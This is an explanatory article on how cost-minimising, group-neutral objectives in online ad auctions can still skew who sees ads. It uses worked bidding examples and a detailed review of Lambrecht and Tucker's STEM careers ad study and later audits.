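# How Neutral Objectives Produce Skewed Outcomes in Ad Auctions and Other Priced Environments

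## How an ad auction decides who sees an ad

Ad delivery is skewed when the audience an online ad reaches differs in make-up from a stated baseline, such as the population the advertiser meant to reach. Skew is a measurement and does not imply wrongdoing. It matters most in ads for jobs, housing and credit, where it can amount to discrimination, and in ads for public services, which people may not learn about if they never see the ad. Some advertisers cause skew on purpose by excluding a group, and researchers and journalists studied that practice first. Less obviously, an ad can also reach one group more than another when the advertiser mentions neither sex nor race and asks only for as many views or clicks as the budget will buy.

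Each time space for an ad opens on someone's screen in Facebook or Instagram, Meta, which owns both, holds an auction to fill it. Google auctions the sponsored places in its search results. Meta has published an outline of how its auction works.

### What the advertiser sets and what the platform decides

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, divide an ad's life into two phases, creation and delivery. Suppose a college wants to fill a free evening course in bookkeeping. In the creation phase, its staff write a headline, pick a picture and add a link. They also choose an audience of adults of any sex who live within twenty miles, a goal of as many clicks as possible, and a budget of $60 over three days. Then delivery begins, and the college has little left to do.

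Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see the ad. Delivery is the platform's process for deciding which of those people do see it. If an advertiser targets the 200,000 adults who live within twenty miles and $60 buys 10,000 showings, at least 190,000 of them will never see the ad, however fairly the platform chooses.

Advertisers can target ads finely. Instagram lets them select people by age, location and interests, or upload a list of email addresses to reach people similar to those on it. It restricts these tools for ads about credit, employment and housing. Ali and colleagues report that Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting such ads by age, gender or ZIP code as part of a legal settlement.

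In recent years, platforms have taken over much of the choice about who sees an ad from advertisers. Meta's Advantage+, a set of automated campaign settings, makes decisions about audience, budget and placement. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), it treats the age range or gender an advertiser enters as a suggestion, and only location and minimum age remain firm limits in practice. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that brands would also lose the power to decide which of Meta's apps carry their ads. An instruction as loose as the college's is therefore close to what Meta now encourages. Such an instruction rules out the advertiser's own targeting as a source of skew and gives the delivery system more people to choose among.

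### The auction for one slot

A woman who lives near the college is scrolling through Instagram and is about to reach an ad slot. Meta's system gathers the ads whose audience includes her. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper by Timmaraju, Zeng and other engineers at Meta, describes how these ads pass through ranking stages before the remaining ones compete in the auction. In the first stage, according to Rijo, a retrieval system named Andromeda narrows tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands while the page loads.

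The ad with the highest total value then wins the slot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is the amount offered for the action the advertiser wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the probability, predicted by Meta's models, that a given person will take that action. According to Instagram's help page, the models may draw on the person's activity both on and off Meta's services. The quality score reflects the ad itself, and falls when people hide the ad or when it has faults such as sensational language.

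The value of one impression to an advertiser is the price per click multiplied by the probability of a click. Timmaraju and colleagues shorten the formula to this monetary value plus a "quality bid".

In an invented example, the college bids 80 cents per click and Meta predicts a 1% chance that the woman will click, so the first term is 0.8 cents. A quality score worth 0.1 cents brings the total to 0.9 cents. A maker of running shoes bids $1.50 per click, but Meta predicts only a 0.4% chance that she will click on its ad, so its first term is 0.6 cents. Its quality score adds 0.2 cents, for a total of 0.8 cents, and the college wins even though it bid little more than half as much.

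If the shoe company values the next viewer more and bids $2.00, its total rises to 1.0 and the college loses, even though the college's ad, bid and predicted click rate haven't changed. The college would also have lost the first auction, with the same bids, if Meta had put the woman's chance of clicking on the course ad at 0.8%, because the college's total would have been only 0.74. Since each slot goes entirely to one winner, a small difference in a bid or a predicted click rate can change who sees the ad.

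### What the winner pays

The ad with the highest total value wins, and a separate rule sets the price. Theorists usually work with a simplified model, the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If three advertisers bid 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 cents for a showing, the first wins and pays 0.7 cents.

Under this rule, a bidder who wants the largest surplus of value over cost does best by bidding its true value, because the winner's own bid does not affect the price. Bidding higher can only add wins that cost more than they are worth, and bidding lower can only lose wins that were worth having. Economists call an auction with this property truthful.

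Not all real platforms follow the rule. In 2019, Google moved its ad exchange, a marketplace for space on other companies' sites, to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. Twitter made the same change for mobile apps in 2020, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024). The model is still a fair guide to what matters for skew. Under either rule, an advertiser has to outbid whoever else wants the same viewer, so the cost of reaching a person depends on how much other advertisers want to reach them.

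### Automated bidding

Software calculated the college's 80-cent bid. In older systems, advertisers entered their own bids, for instance one for each group of search keywords. With automated bidding, they supply a goal and some limits, and software uses these and predictions of how each showing will perform to set a bid for every auction. Meta's software usually sets the bids for the advertiser, and Imana and colleagues point out that Meta does not tell the advertiser what the bids were or what individual viewers cost.

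According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the system uses the advertiser's chosen goal to decide who sees the ad, so a campaign for app installations goes to people likely to install the app. If the college had asked for the most showings instead of the most clicks, the same ad with the same targeting could have reached different people.

According to Meta's *Bid Strategy* page, advertisers can cap the average cost of a result, cap each bid, or set a minimum return on the money spent. They can also set no cap, in which case Meta raises the bid as needed to get the most results from the budget. Rijo notes that Meta recommends this last option for Advantage+ campaigns. Meta warns that costs can rise under this option as a campaign exhausts the least expensive opportunities, which means the software buys those first.

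Aggarwal and colleagues set out the underlying problem in a form that fits the college's campaign well. Number the showings on offer 1, 2, 3 and so on. Showing j has a value vⱼ to the advertiser, here the predicted chance of a click, and a price pⱼ, which in a second-price auction is the highest rival bid. Let xⱼ be 1 if the software buys the showing and 0 if it does not. With a budget of B, the task is to

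maximise Σ vⱼxⱼ, subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B.

If all the values and prices were available in advance, the software could sort the showings by value per dollar, vⱼ/pⱼ, and buy from the top until the money ran out. The last purchase sets a cutoff, k, the lowest value per dollar at which the software buys. In practice the prices are unknown until the auctions take place, but the software can get the same result by bidding vⱼ/k for each showing. In a second-price auction, that bid wins exactly when the price is below vⱼ/k, which means the value per dollar is above k.

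The college's 80 cents per click can come from such a rule, with a cutoff of 1.25 clicks per dollar. For a viewer with a 1% chance of clicking, the college bids 0.8 cents per showing. A larger budget would lower the cutoff and raise every bid by the same proportion. This strategy is called uniform bidding. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, 2021) notes that it is optimal for automated bidders when the auction is truthful. It is not optimal in a first-price auction, where a bidder gains by offering only slightly more than the nearest rival.

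The software has no advance data on the day's auctions, so it finds the right cutoff by estimating k from past data and then adjusting it. One method that Aggarwal and colleagues describe keeps spending per auction close to the average the budget allows by lowering later bids when money is going out too fast and raising them when it is going out too slowly. Spreading a budget over time in this way is called pacing. In Meta's standard version, according to its *Pacing and Scheduling* page, the ad enters every relevant auction and its bid changes over the day. A campaign with a daily budget of $20 that starts at 6 p.m. will spend only about $5 before midnight.

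According to Ali and colleagues, platforms also try not to show one person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, and will sometimes disregard a bid from a recent winner. They do not document the exact mechanism.

### Counting the audience

Suppose the college's three days are over and its results look like this:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Impressions | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
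| Reach | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Clicks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| CPM | $5.00 | $7.50 | $6.00 |
| Click rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. Reach is the number of people who saw the ad at least once. In this example, the men saw the ad twice each on average and the women four times. CPM (cost per mille) is the cost of 1,000 impressions, and the click rate is clicks divided by impressions.

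The size of the skew depends on whether one counts impressions or reach, and on the baseline. Against a baseline of half men and half women, the men's 60% of impressions is a skew of 10 percentage points, and their 75% of reach is a skew of 25 points. Ali and colleagues calculate the make-up of an audience from reach, while Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, use impressions to measure delivery. If the baseline were instead the Instagram users near the college, and 60% of them were men, the impressions would show no skew.

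### Neutral objectives and three causes of skew

A neutral objective is a goal that makes no reference to the group a person belongs to. "The most clicks for $60" is neutral, since a click counts the same whoever makes it. Under the formula for the bidder's task, swapping the labels "man" and "woman" on every viewer, while keeping all the values and prices the same, doesn't change which impressions the software buys. "The most clicks for $60, with at least half the impressions going to women" may well be a fairer instruction, but it isn't neutral, because swapping the labels could change what the software buys.

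Neutrality in this sense applies to the goal alone. It differs from neutral targeting, which means only that the advertiser has not tried to favour or exclude a group. Even when the goal does not mention groups, the values and prices used in the calculation can differ between them.

Corpus and Koenecke distinguish three main causes of skew, and each enters the calculation through a value or a price:

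- Rivals bid more for members of one group, so a limited budget buys fewer impressions among them (the price effect).
- The platform predicts that one group will respond to the ad more than another, perhaps on the strength of a stereotype, and so favours that group (the prediction effect).
- One group really does respond more often, so that even a perfectly accurate prediction would steer the ad toward it.

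The second and third causes are more familiar because they resemble the usual account of algorithmic bias, in which a system learns a pattern from data about people and acts on it. Both may have been absent from the college's campaign. Men and women clicked on its ad at the same rate, and we can suppose that Meta predicted that rate for every viewer. The college asked for clicks and did not care whose they were. Yet men received three impressions for every two that went to women. A bidder can therefore reach a lopsided audience even when neither its data nor its goal is biased.

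## Predicting the skew of a campaign that only seeks value for money

Suppose the college stops asking for clicks and asks only for as many impressions as its budget will buy. Every impression then counts the same, whoever sees the ad, so the calculation no longer uses predictions about who will respond. If we leave quality scores aside, only prices can skew the audience. Anyone who knew what rivals bid for each group could predict the make-up of the audience before the campaign began.

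### Why the best bid is the same for everyone

The college does best by setting a single price ceiling and buying every impression below it and none above it. The ceiling is the same for men and women because the college's goal counts them equally. If the college pays 0.6 cents to show its ad to a woman and passes up a man it could have reached for 0.3 cents, it could have reached the man instead and had 0.3 cents left for someone else. The same is true with the sexes reversed. As long as the college buys any impression that costs more than one it passes up, it can do better by swapping them.

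In a second-price auction, the college can apply this ceiling by bidding it every time. Rivals' bids set the price, so the college pays less for the cheaper group even when it bids the same for both. Bidding less for that group would only make the college lose some impressions that were worth their price.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads*, prove the result for campaigns on TikTok. In the notation of the previous section, they attach a penalty, λ, to each unit of money spent, which turns the bidder's task into maximising

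Σ xⱼ(vⱼ − λpⱼ) + λB.

The budget B is fixed, so the bidder can consider each auction separately. An impression is worth winning when its price is below vⱼ/λ, so the bidder should bid vⱼ/λ. Here λ is the same quantity as the cutoff k, and the best λ is the one that uses up the budget just as the campaign ends. If the campaign's only goal is to be seen, vⱼ is 1 for everybody, so every bid is 1/λ.

### A market in which women cost more

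In a hypothetical example, 2,000 ad slots become available in one day, 1,000 for reaching men and 1,000 for reaching women. The highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $10 CPM for a man's slot and anywhere from $0 to $20 CPM for a woman's.

A bid of $4 CPM beats the highest rival bid in 40% of the auctions for men and 20% of those for women, so the college wins 400 impressions among men and 200 among women. The prices it pays are spread evenly between $0 and $4 CPM and average $2, so the 600 impressions cost $1.20. Men make up 67% of the audience, although half the auctions were for women.

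Other ways of spending the $1.20 buy less. Bids of $3.50 for men and $4.85 for women win 350 and 242 impressions, a total of 592. Bids of $4.50 and $2.74 win 450 and 137, or 587. (Bids that restored parity would also cost the college some of its total.)

Bidding high until the money runs out buys far fewer impressions. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) explains that a bidder who expects to run out of money early should bid less from the start, to stay in the later auctions. Bidding $10 all day would cost the college $7.50, so its $1.20 would run out after 16% of the day, and it would get 240 impressions instead of 600.

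Larger budgets allow higher bids:

| Bid (CPM) | Men's impressions | Women's impressions | Cost | Average CPM, men | Average CPM, women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 400 | 200 | $1.20 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 67% |
| $10 | 1,000 | 500 | $7.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 67% |
| $15 | 1,000 | 750 | $10.63 | $5.00 | $7.50 | 57% |
| $20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $15.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 | 50% |

Raising the budget from $1.20 to $7.50 does not change the skew, because the campaign keeps buying two men's slots for every women's slot until the men's slots run out. After that, every extra dollar goes to women's slots. Reaching parity takes $15, enough to buy every slot in the market, and few advertisers can buy every slot in their market.

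The skew depends on the size of the budget relative to the audience. If the college narrowed its targeting at random to 80 slots of each kind, $1.20 would buy all 160, and the audience would be balanced but about a quarter of its former size.

A larger budget helps only if the advertiser can raise its bid. An advertiser who caps the bid at $4 will stay at 67% however much money is left. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, describe a bidder with no budget limit who values every impression at 20. Rivals bid 5 for men and 21 for women, so the bidder wins only the men's impressions, because the women's cost more than they are worth to it.

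The average prices in the table can mislead anyone trying to diagnose a skew. Rivals bid twice as much for women as for men, but at a $4 bid the college pays an average of $2 CPM for each group, so its staff could easily conclude that the two groups were equally expensive. The averages hide this difference because they include only the auctions the college wins, and it loses the expensive ones. They diverge at a bid of $15, just when the skew begins to shrink. Equal averages therefore don't show that competition was equal, although when the college bids the same amount for both groups, unequal averages, like the $5.00 and $7.50 in its original results, do show unequal competition.

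### When women respond more

Suppose the college goes back to asking for clicks, and women click at a rate of 1.27% against 1% for men. The software bids in proportion to the click rate, so it bids 1.27 times as much for a woman as for a man. With $1.20 to spend, it bids about $3.65 for men and $4.63 for women, and wins 364 and 231 impressions respectively. Men are still 61% of the audience, because the software bids more for women but not twice as much.

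The general condition follows from the same reasoning. Let s be the factor by which rivals' bids for women exceed their bids for men, and let ρ be the women's click rate divided by the men's. In this market, where each group has the same number of slots and neither is sold out,

men's share of impressions = s / (s + ρ).

With s = 2, men make up 67% of the audience when ρ = 1 and 61% when ρ = 1.27. If women clicked twice as often as men, the audience would be balanced, and if they clicked three times as often, men would make up 40% of it. Women are under-represented whenever the price ratio exceeds the response ratio. This holds for other patterns of rival bids, provided the pattern for women is the pattern for men with every bid multiplied by s and the budget is too small to buy everyone.

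The price ratio here is the ratio of rivals' bids. The prices an advertiser actually pays don't help it predict the skew. In the example with clicks, the college pays an average of $1.82 CPM for men and $2.31 for women, a ratio of 1.27, which is exactly the response ratio. Each click therefore costs about 18 cents whether a man or a woman makes it. If rivals bid three times as much for women, the college would still pay as much per click for women as for men, but it would show its ad to fewer women.

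### How one retailer raises the price for everyone

The example assumed that rivals bid more for women. A single advertiser can cause this. Suppose the highest rival bid is initially between $0 and $10 for both groups. The college bids $4, wins 400 impressions from each, and spends $1.60. Then a clothing retailer that targets only women enters and bids $6 CPM in a random half of the auctions for them.

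In those auctions, a $4 bid can no longer win. The college's impressions fall to 200 among women and stay at 400 among men, so men become 67% of the audience. The college now has 40 cents left over, so its automated bidding raises the bid for everyone to about $4.62, which buys 462 impressions among men and 231 among women. Although the retailer bid only for women, the college now buys 169 fewer impressions among women and 62 more among men than on the day before the retailer came.

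Richer advertisers pay more after the change. One that bids $8 to reach women still wins 800 of their 1,000 slots, but its average price rises from $4.00 to $5.13 CPM.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, give an even simpler version. A clothing advertiser that targets women and an employer that targets everyone each have $30 and bid $1 per impression, with ties settled at random. Men and women visit the site alternately. After 20 men and 20 women have visited, the employer has spent its $30 reaching all the men and, on average, half the women. Its audience is two-thirds male only because the clothing advertiser didn't bid on men.

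Very small differences can matter when bids are close. Celis and colleagues also consider an advertiser that bids slightly more than $1 for men and slightly less than $1 for women. A rival that bids exactly $1 for both reaches only women, even though its bids are neutral.

Lambrecht and Tucker call this effect "crowding out", and others call it competitive spillover. It can happen without anyone behaving badly. Nasr and Tschantz observe that most people would accept a cosmetics company's decision to advertise to women, and that choices which look reasonable individually can combine to keep women from seeing a job-related ad. Their example is an ad for the Barrett Group, a career-coaching service. In earlier research, Google showed this ad more often to simulated men than to simulated women. Google suggested that other advertisers might have outbid the company for women, which Nasr and Tschantz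 treat as one possible cause among several.

A group can also become expensive to reach without anyone targeting it. Corpus and Koenecke note that competition rises when members of a group are scarce on a platform, because the same advertisers are then bidding for fewer ad slots.

### Where the model is too simple

Real bids are less evenly spread than in the previous example. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues drew rival prices from a log-normal distribution fitted to TikTok's auction data, which has many low prices and a long tail of very high ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the median rival bid is $5 for men and $10 for women, with the same proportional spread (a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm). A bid of $1 then produces an audience that is 83% men, a bid of $4 produces one that is 70% men, and a bid of $20 produces one that is 55% men. The skew now shrinks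 steadily as the budget grows, with no flat stretch at 67%, and the smallest advertisers have the most lopsided audiences.

The price ratio can even give the wrong direction for the skew if the two groups' prices are distributed differently. If men's prices still run from $0 to $10, as in the first example, but half the women's slots have rival bids between $0 and $4 and the other half between $16 and $20, the women's average is still $10. A bid of $4 now wins 500 women's impressions and 400 men's, so the skew runs toward women even though their average price is higher. A bid of $10 wins 500 women's impressions and 1,000 men's, so the skew runs toward men. Predicting an audience requires knowing what fraction of each group's slots the bid can win, which can't be worked out from the average price.

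The example also gives everyone in a group the same click rate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) simulates a platform where click probabilities vary between people but have the same distribution for men and women, with an average of 4.8%. The platform earns 0.2 per click on an opportunity ad, and it shows the ad when 0.2 times the person's chance of clicking exceeds what it could earn by showing something else. For men, the alternative is worth 0.03, so a man sees the ad if his chance of clicking is above 15%. If the alternative were worth 0.1 for women, a woman would need a chance above 50%. Under the assumed distribution, about 9% of men and 3.4% of women would qualify, and the audience would be 73% men. The women who saw the ad would be more likely to click, on average, than the men who saw it, so the advertiser's report would show a higher click rate for women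 even though the sexes were equally interested. It is therefore risky to take ρ from a campaign's own results.

First-price auctions complicate the bidding rule, because a bidder gains by offering less where competition is weak. *Contextual Standard Auctions with Budgets* (2021) describes bidders who reduce their bids twice, once to stay within the budget and again to avoid overpaying given the competition in a particular auction. The second reduction can differ between groups. With the log-normal prices above and a budget of $2.59, the best first-price bids are about $3.92 for men and $4.60 for women. The skew is nearly the same as in a second-price auction with that budget, with men making up 65% of the audience instead of 66%. In the original example, where prices are evenly spread, the best first-price bids are the same for both groups, and at small budgets men are still 67% of the audience.

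A single ceiling works only approximately on search pages, because they have several ad positions. *Budget Optimization in Search-Based Advertising Auctions* (Feldman, Muthukrishnan and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which a bid just under $2.00 per click earns an expected 0.25 clicks for $0.40. A bid of $2.00 moves the ad to a better position and earns 0.45 clicks for $0.90. The extra 0.2 clicks cost $2.50 each, well above the bid, because the better position raises the price of all the clicks. The paper proves that an advertiser who alternates between two bids, each the same for all keywords, can still get at least 63% of the clicks the best possible strategy would get. In early tests on Google's auction records, such strategies did much better.

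Finally, the model assumes that the software knows the right bid from the start and that rivals don't react to it. To find that bid during the campaign, Chen and colleagues propose fitting a curve to how much recent bids spent, with spending never falling as the bid rises, and choosing the bid that should use up the right portion of the remaining budget. In a simulated campaign, this method bought 24,582 impressions, and the best constant bid bought 24,584. The pacing method described in the previous section bought 22,754, about 7% fewer. Aggarwal and colleagues report that if market conditions are stable, the shortfall of a method of this kind is guaranteed to grow no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, so it becomes a smaller share of a longer campaign.

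An unsteady bid doesn't by itself change the skew in the constructed market, since any bid below $10 wins two men's impressions for each woman's. But the timing of the spending could change it. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues, the older methods tended to use up the budget before the day ended. If more women than men were online in the evening, a campaign that ran out of money in the afternoon would miss them for a reason unrelated to their price.

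## The STEM careers ad that fewer women saw

*Algorithmic Bias?*, a 2019 paper by Anja Lambrecht of London Business School and Catherine Tucker of MIT, is the source of the idea that rival advertisers can crowd women out of a neutral ad's audience. In the paper's field test, a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) advertised on Facebook to men and women in 191 countries. Men received 28% more impressions than women, although women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it.

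### One ad in 191 countries

The ad showed a picture representing the STEM fields and the words "Information about STEM careers". Any adult on Facebook could see it. The website ran a separate campaign in each country, bid at most $0.20 per click, and paused a campaign at the end of the day once more than 5,000 people had seen the ad. In 29 countries the ad hadn't reached 5,000 people after a week, so the website raised its bid there to at most $0.60. These tended to be wealthy countries with high ad prices, such as Switzerland and the United States.

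Facebook reported the results by age and sex:

| Age | Men's impressions | Women's impressions | Men's excess | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
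| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 28% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

The gap was widest in the prime career years, peaking in proportion at ages 35 to 44 and in absolute terms at ages 25 to 34, where men received 167,000 more impressions than women. Women clicked at a higher rate than men in every age group. Lambrecht and Tucker's rates, 0.167% for women and 0.131% for men, are slightly lower than those in the bottom row because they are averages across campaigns, while the bottom row pools all the clicks.

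Counting people instead of impressions makes the gap larger, because the women who saw the ad saw it more often than the men did. After controlling for country and age, Lambrecht and Tucker estimate that the ad reached an average of 228 fewer women than men per age group in each country. Groups defined by country, age and sex averaged 616 viewers, so by that estimate about 59% of the people reached were men.

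Lambrecht and Tucker call the study a field test rather than a field experiment because it involved no randomisation. They also used only one ad, so they could not see how Facebook would have treated a different one. The results therefore establish a skew but not its cause, and the rest of the paper checks possible causes against other data.

### Whether women clicked less or used Facebook less

Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, so a lower click rate among women cannot explain why an algorithm that seeks clicks would favour men. Lambrecht and Tucker also asked 75 men and 77 women in the United States to rate how likely they would be to click on the ad, from 1 to 5. The averages were almost the same, 2.05 for men and 2.11 for women.

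This evidence rules out an accurate prediction that women would click less, but Facebook's models could have made a mistaken one. They could have wrongly predicted from the ad's subject that men would be more interested, so that the ad wasn't shown to some women who would have clicked. In the same survey, 19% of respondents thought the ad was aimed at men and under 3% thought it was aimed at women, so even this plain ad was somewhat associated with men. The auction may also partly explain women's higher click rate. As in Baumann's simulation, if women are harder to win, the ad will reach only those with an unusually high chance of clicking.

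Lambrecht and Tucker found no sign that Facebook was trying to get equal numbers of clicks from each group, which would have meant showing the ad less to people who click more. Men and women produced nearly the same number of clicks, 3,570 and 3,507, but clicks varied widely between age groups.

Lower use of Facebook probably doesn't explain why fewer women saw the ad. In the United States, women made up 54% of users and in a typical month liked about twice as many posts as men. Facebook's tool also estimated that an American campaign aimed at people interested in science or engineering could reach 33 million women and 26 million men.

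The worldwide figures are weaker evidence of a skew. Women made up 59% of active users, but men held 56% of profiles and received 56% of the ad's impressions. The impressions therefore show no skew when compared with profiles, but a skew of 15 percentage points toward men when compared with active users. Neither baseline suits this campaign well, because it stopped at roughly 5,000 viewers per country, so small countries counted for nearly as much as large ones. The right baseline would be the active men and women in each country, with countries weighted as they were in the campaign. Without it, the size of the skew is uncertain, although men clearly received more of the impressions.

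### Whether the algorithm learned local prejudice

Lambrecht and Tucker tested whether the gap between the numbers of men and women reached was larger in countries where women have fewer opportunities, as it should be if Facebook's system had learned from earlier campaigns that job ads in some countries went mostly to men. They used World Bank data on women's participation in the labour force, girls' primary and secondary education, and a general index of equality between the sexes. For each measure, they compared countries above the median with the rest. The gap did not differ significantly on any measure, or between richer and poorer countries.

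The test was weak because the World Bank had labour data for only 80 of the countries, education data for 90 and the equality index for 42, and Lambrecht and Tucker counted every country with missing data as not above the median. An equal country with no data would therefore be placed in the unequal group, making any difference between the groups harder to detect.

The appendix repeats the analysis with impressions, and two of the comparisons are then significant. In countries with high female secondary education, the gap was about 200 impressions per age group, compared with about 600 elsewhere, as the prejudice explanation predicts. But in countries where more women work, the gap was about 780, compared with 330 elsewhere, the opposite of what it predicts. Local prejudice doesn't consistently explain the skew, although data this patchy can't rule it out.

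### What it cost to reach women

The website paid an average of $0.12086 for a click from a man and $0.12087 for a click from a woman. Women could still have been more expensive to reach, because the website had set the same maximum bid for both and the average leaves out the auctions it lost.

Lambrecht and Tucker therefore looked for evidence of what rivals were bidding. In 2016, Facebook suggested an average bid to advertisers for any audience they chose. It gave only one figure for the whole audience, so an advertiser who targeted both sexes would not have noticed a difference between them. Lambrecht and Tucker collected the suggestions separately for each sex and age group in each country. The suggested bids averaged 45 cents, well above the 20 cents the website was offering in most countries, and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men.

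The estimated premium for women was about 12 cents at ages 25 to 34 and 10 cents at ages 35 to 44, but only 1 cent at ages 18 to 24. This broadly matches the pattern in the ad's delivery and is the best evidence in the paper for the price effect. The match is weaker at older ages, since the premium was only about 3 cents at ages 45 to 54, where men received 37% more impressions, and 8 cents above 54, where the gap in impressions was smaller. The estimates are also noisy, because suggested bids ranged from 1 cent to $15.70, and the extra premium at ages 25 to 34 is only weakly significant.

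The premium also looks too small to explain the whole skew. Five cents on an average of 45 is about 12%. If women click more than men on rivals' ads by the same proportion as on this one, a 12% premium per click would give men 53% of impressions in the simple market of the previous section. They actually received 56%. The premium may have been larger for the cheap slots that a 20-cent bid could win, or something besides price may have contributed.

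To explain why advertisers would pay more to reach women, Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that American consumers spend. They also obtained data from a large retailer of household and fashion goods that had run identical Facebook campaigns for men and women. Women who clicked were more likely than men to put something in their shopping cart, and the difference was largest among younger people. A click from a woman was therefore probably worth more to this retailer, though Lambrecht and Tucker had no data on completed purchases. Data from one American retailer can make the price explanation plausible but can't show what advertisers were bidding in 191 countries.

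In the paper's abstract, Lambrecht and Tucker state without qualification that the skew arose because younger women are more expensive to reach. They are more careful in the closing section, where they call their result on rivals' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not see how Facebook's algorithm worked. They also did not know how Facebook calculated its suggested bids, which they used only as a rough guide to competition.

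### Google, Instagram and Twitter

Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads in the United States on Instagram, Twitter and Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' websites. The costs per 1,000 impressions below are calculated from the spending, click rates and costs per click they reported.

| | Women's impressions | Men's impressions | Women's share | Click rate, women and men | CPM, women and men |
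|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26,817 | 38,000 | 41% | 1.71%, 0.97% | $3.40, $1.80 |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 14% | 0.27%, 0.59% | $4.70, $5.60 |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | 44% | not available | $0.59, $0.71 |

Men received more impressions on all three platforms, but only the Google results clearly fit the price explanation. On Google, which did not know the sex of 13% of the audience, women clicked far more often than men and their impressions cost almost twice as much. But Google required some form of targeting, and Lambrecht and Tucker chose keywords such as "engineering careers", so the ad may have appeared mainly on pages that more men read.

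On Instagram, where the paper's text gives women's share as 15%, men were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that this may have made the skew worse, and note that a click from a woman cost $1.74, against $0.95 for a man. But cost per click rises when fewer people click, and impressions shown to women cost less than those shown to men. The women's click rate is also based on only about four clicks. Impressions shown to women cost less on Twitter too, and Twitter didn't report click rates by sex. A skew toward men may well be common across platforms, as Lambrecht and Tucker argue, but these small tests don't show that it has the same cause everywhere.

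### Competition and published code

Lambrecht and Tucker contrast their result with the economist Gary Becker's argument that competition should gradually eliminate discrimination. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire a group, its members will accept lower wages, so a firm without the prejudice can hire them cheaply and gain an advantage over its competitors. The argument depends on the excluded group being cheaper to employ.

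Women were the more expensive group to advertise to. An advertiser that shifted its spending from men to women would pay more for each impression and fall behind a rival that didn't, so it has no competitive reason to correct the skew. The cost of telling women about engineering jobs depends on what other advertisers, such as shops selling picture frames, will pay to reach them, not on the social value of the information. This argument applies only to groups that other advertisers prize. A group they neglected would be cheap to reach, and a campaign optimized for cost-effectiveness would show it more ads.

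Lambrecht and Tucker also argue that requiring companies to publish their algorithms, a policy Angela Merkel supported as Germany's chancellor, would not have warned regulators of the skew. Someone reading the code would have found a program that kept advertisers' costs down, with nothing in it about women. The skew arose because the program ran in a market where advertisers bid more to reach women.

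This is a good argument against relying on code alone. It is much weaker against other kinds of disclosure, since Lambrecht and Tucker found the skew themselves in figures that Facebook gives to advertisers, and data on rivals' bids would have helped them explain it. It also assumes that their price account is right. If Facebook's models had underestimated women's interest, an inspection of the models and their predictions might have revealed the problem. (The obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women failed because Facebook rejected an employment ad aimed at one sex.)

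### Later evidence on the cause

Later experiments in *Discrimination through optimization* tested the price explanation directly by changing only an ad's budget. Other studies found skews that price doesn't readily explain. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compared ads in North Carolina for delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart, which were chosen because they employ different proportions of men and women. On Facebook, the Domino's ad reached an audience with a larger share of men than the Instacart ad did, but LinkedIn showed no such difference. High bids to reach women should affect two ads for driving jobs about equally, so the difference on Facebook probably came from how its system rated the ads.

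A more recent case closely resembles the STEM ad. In 2024, a US state agency used Google Search ads to promote a website for people starting businesses, and wanted to reach men and women equally. Corpus and Koenecke found that, among users whose sex Google had inferred, men received 55% of the impressions in a campaign optimized for clicks. In a second campaign with the same ads, keywords and budget, but optimized for further clicks on the website's resources, men received 48.6%. When the researchers later targeted each sex separately, showing the ads to women cost more per 1,000 impressions in both campaigns.

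A higher price for women was therefore not enough to produce a mostly male audience. The two campaigns may have reached different audiences because people responded to them differently. Men clicked on the ad more often in the first campaign, while women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website in the second. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause.

The most direct challenge came from a French study, *STEM and teens* (2018), in which Cecere, Jean and colleagues advertised a computer science school to pupils aged 16 to 19 at 101 high schools and paid by the impression. Teenagers make a useful test because Lambrecht and Tucker found no significant price premium for reaching girls aged 13 to 17. Boys received an average of 241 impressions per school, age group and day, and girls received 213. A thousand impressions cost €0.389 for boys and €0.395 for girls, a difference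 that wasn't significant. Cecere and colleagues concluded that price couldn't explain the gap and that the algorithm was biased.

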